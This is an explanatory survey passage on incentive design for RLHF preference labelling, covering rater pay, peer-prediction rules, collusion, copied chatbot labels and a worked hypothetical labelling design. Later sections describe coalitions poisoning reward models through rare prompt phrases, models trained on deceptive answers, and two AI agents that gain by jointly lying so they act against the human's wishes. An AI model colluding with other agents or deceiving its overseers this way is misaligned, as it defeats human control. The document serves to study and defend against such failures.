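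Smaller studies often hide check questions among the real ones. *PlaylistEval* (2026) paid Mechanical Turk workers an average of $8.23 an hour and had three people judge each pair of answers. One question in ten was a trivial attention check, and the researchers discarded every rating from anyone who failed one. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) used the same share of checks when collecting factual labels. It paid $7.50 an hour and required workers to have 500 approved tasks and a good score on an English test. Attention checks catch people who click at random, but colluders can easily recognise and pass them.

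Other projects invest more in each rater. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) selected three people through a pilot study on the platform Prolific and paid them about $18 an hour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained all its raters, tested their attention and had people audit their written explanations. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater completed 26 conversations. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices developers must make about selecting raters, validating labels and combining them, and finds that current projects make these choices very differently.

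Workers themselves report less regular pay. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertises $50 an hour for writing hard mathematical prompts. Half the assigned tasks pay $25 an hour for reviewing other people's prompts, and a prompt that the model solves quickly pays nothing. In a survey of 160 American data workers by CWA, a communications workers' union, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. These workers have good reason to finish each task as fast as they can.

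Honest raters are also less consistent than in the running example, where two different raters agree 80 percent of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The study also removed 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, missing answers and similar faults.

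### Where practice departs from the theory

Rules that pay for agreement across many tasks need items that look alike before raters read them. HelpSteer3 mixes 14 programming languages with 13 natural ones, and raters can immediately see which kind of prompt they have. Randomizing the order of the answers helps because it makes "left" and "right" equally common, but raters still know things about each pair that the payment rule ignores. For example, a rater may prefer the shorter of two answers but know that most colleagues like long ones, and so expect another rater to agree with probability 0.45. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts the 50 percent agreement expected by chance. If agreement pays $1, this rater loses 5 cents on average by being honest and gains 5 cents by choosing the longer answer.

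The theory also assumes that raters make independent errors. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters mostly gave decisive scores, while Translated's more often gave scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, perhaps unintentionally, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Raters who learn the same habits from one vendor will agree more than their individual opinions warrant, even if they never communicate.

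The assumption of a common prior is hard to defend for thousands of people in 77 countries. They would all need the same beliefs about how often their colleagues prefer, say, a blunt answer to a polite one.

The theory's incentives work only if raters' scores affect their pay. Raters who have passed an attention check gain nothing from it by reading more carefully. A filter that rejects labels for disagreeing with other raters' labels can create an incentive by accident. If a vendor stops hiring people whose labels are often rejected, raters who want to keep the job do best by guessing what the others will say.

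Finally, a platform may not know how many people work for it. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and nearly all of them worked on training language models, so the trade in verified accounts described earlier takes place in this market. Requiring 500 approved tasks keeps out new accounts, but it also makes established accounts more valuable to rent.

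### Paying for comparisons that fit together

If answer A is better than B, a third answer C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this. When a rater compares A with B, the firm finds one colleague who compared C with B and another who compared C with A.

- If the rater chose A, the rule pays $2 if C beat B and charges $2 if C beat A.
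- If the rater chose B, the rule pays $2 if B beat C and charges $2 if A beat C.

The proof needs a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then

P(A beats C) > the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C).

The formula for raters' choices that the previous section described, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, has this property. Chen and colleagues also assume that every answer seems equally good before anyone reads it, and that the probabilities don't depend on who judges a pair.

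Suppose all six rankings of three answers are equally likely, and an answer beats the one just below it 80 percent of the time and the one two places below it 90 percent of the time. An honest rater's choice matches the first colleague's 60 percent of the time and the second colleague's 40 percent of the time, so the expected payment is $2 × 0.6 − $2 × 0.4 = $0.40. Raters who guess or always give the same answer have an expected payment of zero. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which they all reverse every choice, which pays the same.

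Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data. In one dataset, people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers selected 249 women of similar age and background, to avoid large violations of transitivity, and calculated what each would have earned over 100 random draws. More than 75 percent would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The rule also worked in less similar groups.

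A second version of the rule uses friendships instead of transitivity, paying people for agreeing with a friend and charging them for agreeing with a stranger. On data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, people reporting whether they listened to Lady Gaga would have earned an average of 37 cents at the same rates, and almost nothing if they had answered at random. This version pays friends to agree, and friends are also the people who can most easily collude.

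The raters in both datasets weren't responding to the payments, so the tests show that honest answers would have paid better than random ones, but not that the rule makes people honest. The tests also leave out collusion. In the first version, if the firm pays three raters for the three comparisons among A, B and C, their payments total $2 when the choices form a ranking and −$6 when they form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Honest raters in the example produce a cycle 10 percent of the time, so they share an average of $1.20. Raters who always choose the longer answer never produce a cycle, so they share $2 every time, or 67 cents each.

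This agreement needs no enforcement, because a rater does best by going by length if everyone else does. A rater who sees that A is longer than B expects C to be longer than B with probability two thirds and longer than A with probability one third. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that raters see nothing except their own opinion of the pair. Chen and colleagues accept that equilibria with different strategies for different raters might pay more than honesty, but expect them to require complex coordination. Raters need no such coordination to choose the longer answer.

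When length is unrelated to quality, raters who judge by length earn more than they would in an honest group only if they make up over 60 percent of the crowd. If reading takes each rater effort equivalent to 10 cents, the threshold falls to 45 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that any payment based on these three reports that always makes honesty the strict best reply is a multiple of theirs, plus an amount the rater cannot influence, so a different formula would not help much. They also warn that the rule may fail where preferences are polarised, and that it does not account for raters who want to distort the ranking.

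### When raters ask the same chatbot

Raters who consult the same chatbot coordinate without intending to. The chatbot works like the shared coin that defeats the multi-task rules, except that its answers also look sensible. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses from language models. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

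All these figures concern written answers. Researchers recognised chatbot text mainly by its style and by how fast it arrived, and about a third of those who noticed it mentioned close similarity between workers' answers. A preference label is a single click with no style, so the extent of copying in preference labels is much less certain. Some projects require written explanations, which reviewers can inspect, but a chatbot can write those too.

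Labels copied from a language model would shift the data towards more facts marked relevant and higher ratings. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, people judged about 20 percent of the listed facts about a user relevant to a prompt, while language models judged 40 to 60 percent relevant. Llama 3.3 gave personalised answers an average rating of 4.02, compared with 3.18 from people.

A firm can ask a chatbot the same questions and give raters credit only for agreement that the chatbot does not explain. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, do this by adapting Correlated Agreement:

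1. Ask a chatbot to label the items.
2. Sort the items by the chatbot's label.
3. Reward two raters for agreeing on the same item, and subtract their agreement on two different items that the chatbot labelled the same way.

In the running example, suppose each rater recognises the better answer 88.7 percent of the time, so that two raters agree on 80 percent of items, and the chatbot recognises it 70 percent of the time. Under the ordinary rule, honest raters earn 30 cents and two raters who copy the chatbot earn 50 cents. Under the adjusted rule, raters who copy the chatbot earn nothing because they agree as often on different items as on the same one, while honest raters earn 25 cents.

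The adjustment is weaker if raters use a different chatbot from the firm's. If the two chatbots agree on 80 percent of items, raters who copy theirs earn 32 cents, again more than honest raters. In this example, honesty pays better only if the chatbots agree on more than about 85 percent of items. A very accurate chatbot also reduces what honest raters earn. If it recognises the better answer 95 percent of the time, they earn only 6 cents, because their ratings add so little information to the chatbot's.

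Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way of mixing an honest opinion with a chatbot's answer, but it requires the firm's chatbot to account for nearly all the agreement among the raters' chatbots. This condition failed in their data, where even repeated answers from one model remained related after the adjustment. The weaker guarantee covers raters who are honest on some items and copy or guess on the rest. It requires two honest raters' answers to be more closely related, after the adjustment, than those of two copyists or of a copyist and an honest rater. This condition generally held when the firm and the copyists used the same model.

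They then planted simulated cheats in a set of 10,461 human comparisons of chatbot answers. Up to 20 percent of the raters copied GPT-4, up to 20 percent guessed, and up to 20 percent nearly always gave the most common label. The adjusted score ranked a real rater above a cheat 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for ordinary Correlated Agreement. Its accuracy was at least 77 percent in nine out of ten trials, while the ordinary score's accuracy fell to 43 percent or lower, worse than chance, in one out of ten. For most of the models and datasets tested, the adjusted score beat the ordinary one even when the firm had chatbot labels for only half the items. However, the copyists all used the firm's own model, and the five models in the study are now old.

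### How many coordinated labels it takes

A reward model trained on pooled choices learns to favour the answer that wins more often. If a fraction h of honest raters prefer an answer and a coalition with a share f of the labels always votes against it, the answer loses once

h(1 − f) < 1/2.

To reverse the majority preference, the coalition needs 44 percent of the labels when 90 percent of honest raters prefer the answer, 17 percent when 60 percent do, and 9 percent when 55 percent do. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their slight preferences only 59 percent of the time, so a coalition can reverse slight preferences much more easily than strong ones.

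Random assignment limits how often a coalition can outvote the other raters on a pair. If each pair goes to five raters and 10 percent of all raters collude, the colluders form a majority on fewer than 1 percent of pairs. At 30 percent, they form a majority on 16 percent. Colluding raters can avoid this limit if they can choose or skip tasks. A coalition that provides 1 percent of all labels could provide half the labels on a topic that makes up 2 percent of the project by working only on that topic.

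Prompts that raters write themselves are even easier for colluding raters to exploit. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, raters wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation. A coalition could put a rare phrase in its prompts and always prefer the same kind of answer. Honest raters would not see the phrase, so their labels would not contradict even a small coalition's.

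Raters who coordinate can sway the reward model with a tenth of the labels where honest raters are almost evenly split, and with far fewer where no one else is rating. The effect on the chatbot also depends on training. Optimising hard against the reward model can amplify a small bias, while a strong penalty for departing from the original model dampens it.

### Models as reporters

Language models can also be the reporters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second, usually weaker model predict a third model's answer to the same question:

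score = log P(third model's answer, given this answer) − log P(third model's answer).

If reading the answer raises that probability from 20 to 40 percent, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. An answer that does not help scores zero, and a misleading one scores below zero.

Qiu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used a 135-million-parameter predictor to rank answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

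Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and the one with the highest payoff, if all the models share a prior. With different priors, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of answering and predicting models are large and varied. Neither result covers coalitions, and they name collusion as an open problem. In a test with four models and a predictor of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive. With a predictor of 360 million parameters, honest answers sometimes still scored higher when three of the four models were deceptive. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, where a firm is more likely to need human opinions.

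Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what a designer could achieve with AI agents if rewards had no upper limit. A reward in training is only a number, so increasing it need not cost money. Their rule, like Crémer and McLean's bets, scores each agent's report against the other agents' reports. It also cancels whatever the agent would gain from acting on its own preferences and sets an infinite penalty for any action the designer did not ask for. If agents with different private information always hold different beliefs about each other, the designer can get them to carry out any plan they are capable of. The agents need not share a prior, but the designer must know what each type of agent believes.

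In their example, two agents each receive a high or low signal. In the good state both signals are high, and in the bad state one agent, chosen at random, gets a low signal. The human wants the agents to act only in the good state, but the agents always want to act. An agent with a high signal believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other's is also high, and an agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high. In either case, reporting honestly raises the agent's expected score by 2/9 of a point, and the designer can multiply this gain by any number.

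That deters an agent from lying alone, but the two can gain by lying together. If both always report "high", their total score in the bad state rises from 10/9 to 14/9, and both then act when the human does not want them to. The agent with the low signal loses 2/9 and the other gains 6/9, so both expect to gain if they agree to this before seeing their signals. Scaling up the scores increases the gain from this agreement and the loss from lying alone by the same factor.

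### A design for one labelling project

A hypothetical firm needs labels for 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers and hires 400 people. It sends each pair to three raters drawn at random, so everyone judges 150 pairs. The two answers in each pair appear in random order. Judging a pair takes five minutes. Raters who skip the reading save four of those minutes, which they value at 60 cents.

After all the labels are in, staff pick the better answer in 3,000 random pairs, and the firm asks a chatbot about the same pairs. If staff and the chatbot disagree on 1,000 of them, the firm uses those as checks, along with 1,000 on which they agree. A rater who always copied the chatbot, or always contradicted it, will then match staff on half the checks. If honest raters match staff on 65 percent, slightly less often than people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves, they match 15 points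 more often than either. The checks cover a tenth of all pairs, so the break-even formula for spot checks gives a bonus of $40 per match (0.1 × $40 × 0.15 = $0.60).

If the bonus is their only pay, honest raters average $2.60 a pair and those who copy or guess average $2.00. A flat wage of $18 an hour would cost the firm $1.50 a pair, so using the bonus to make reading worthwhile raises the cost of 60,000 labels from $90,000 to $156,000, not counting staff time. Each rater faces only about 15 checks, so luck typically moves an honest rater's total of $390 by about $75 in either direction. The bonus also rewards raters for predicting what staff prefer, which suits a firm that wants raters to apply its own standards but not one that wants to learn what the public likes.

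The firm doesn't pay raters for agreeing with each other, because such payments would make collusion more profitable. It uses Zhang and colleagues' adjusted score only to decide whose work to audit. The final label is the median of the three scores instead of HelpSteer3's rounded average, which raters can influence by exaggerating. The strategyproof training rules in an earlier section would protect against more elaborate lies, but they need many more comparisons from each rater.

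| Part of the design | What it guarantees | Who still defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | 20 colluders have a majority on fewer than 1% of pairs | One person with 100 accounts, who has a majority on 16% |
| Bonus for matching staff | Reading pays better than guessing or copying the firm's chatbot, whatever other raters do | Raters who share a chatbot that predicts staff better, or who copy a colleague who reads |
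| Adjusted agreement score | Raters who copy the firm's chatbot on some or all pairs score below honest ones, if the weaker condition holds | Raters who share a cue the firm has not thought of |
| Median of three scores | No group gains by exaggerating on a single pair, without side payments | Raters who trade votes across pairs |

Colluders in a small group have difficulty copying each other, because in a group of 20 only 9 percent of each member's pairs are also assigned to another member. If one person owns 100 accounts, 44 percent of each account's pairs are also assigned to another of their accounts, and they can read each of those pairs once and reuse the label. These labels are as accurate as honest ones, but the firm gets only one opinion on a pair when it has paid for two or three.

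The bonus does even less to stop an owner who wants to change the model. Suppose the owner cares about one topic, which makes up 400 of the 20,000 pairs, and reads and labels the rest honestly. The accounts submit about 300 labels on that topic. Reversing all of them costs the owner $360 in lost bonuses, or $1.20 per label. With a quarter of the votes, the owner can reverse the majority on any question where fewer than two thirds of honest raters agree.
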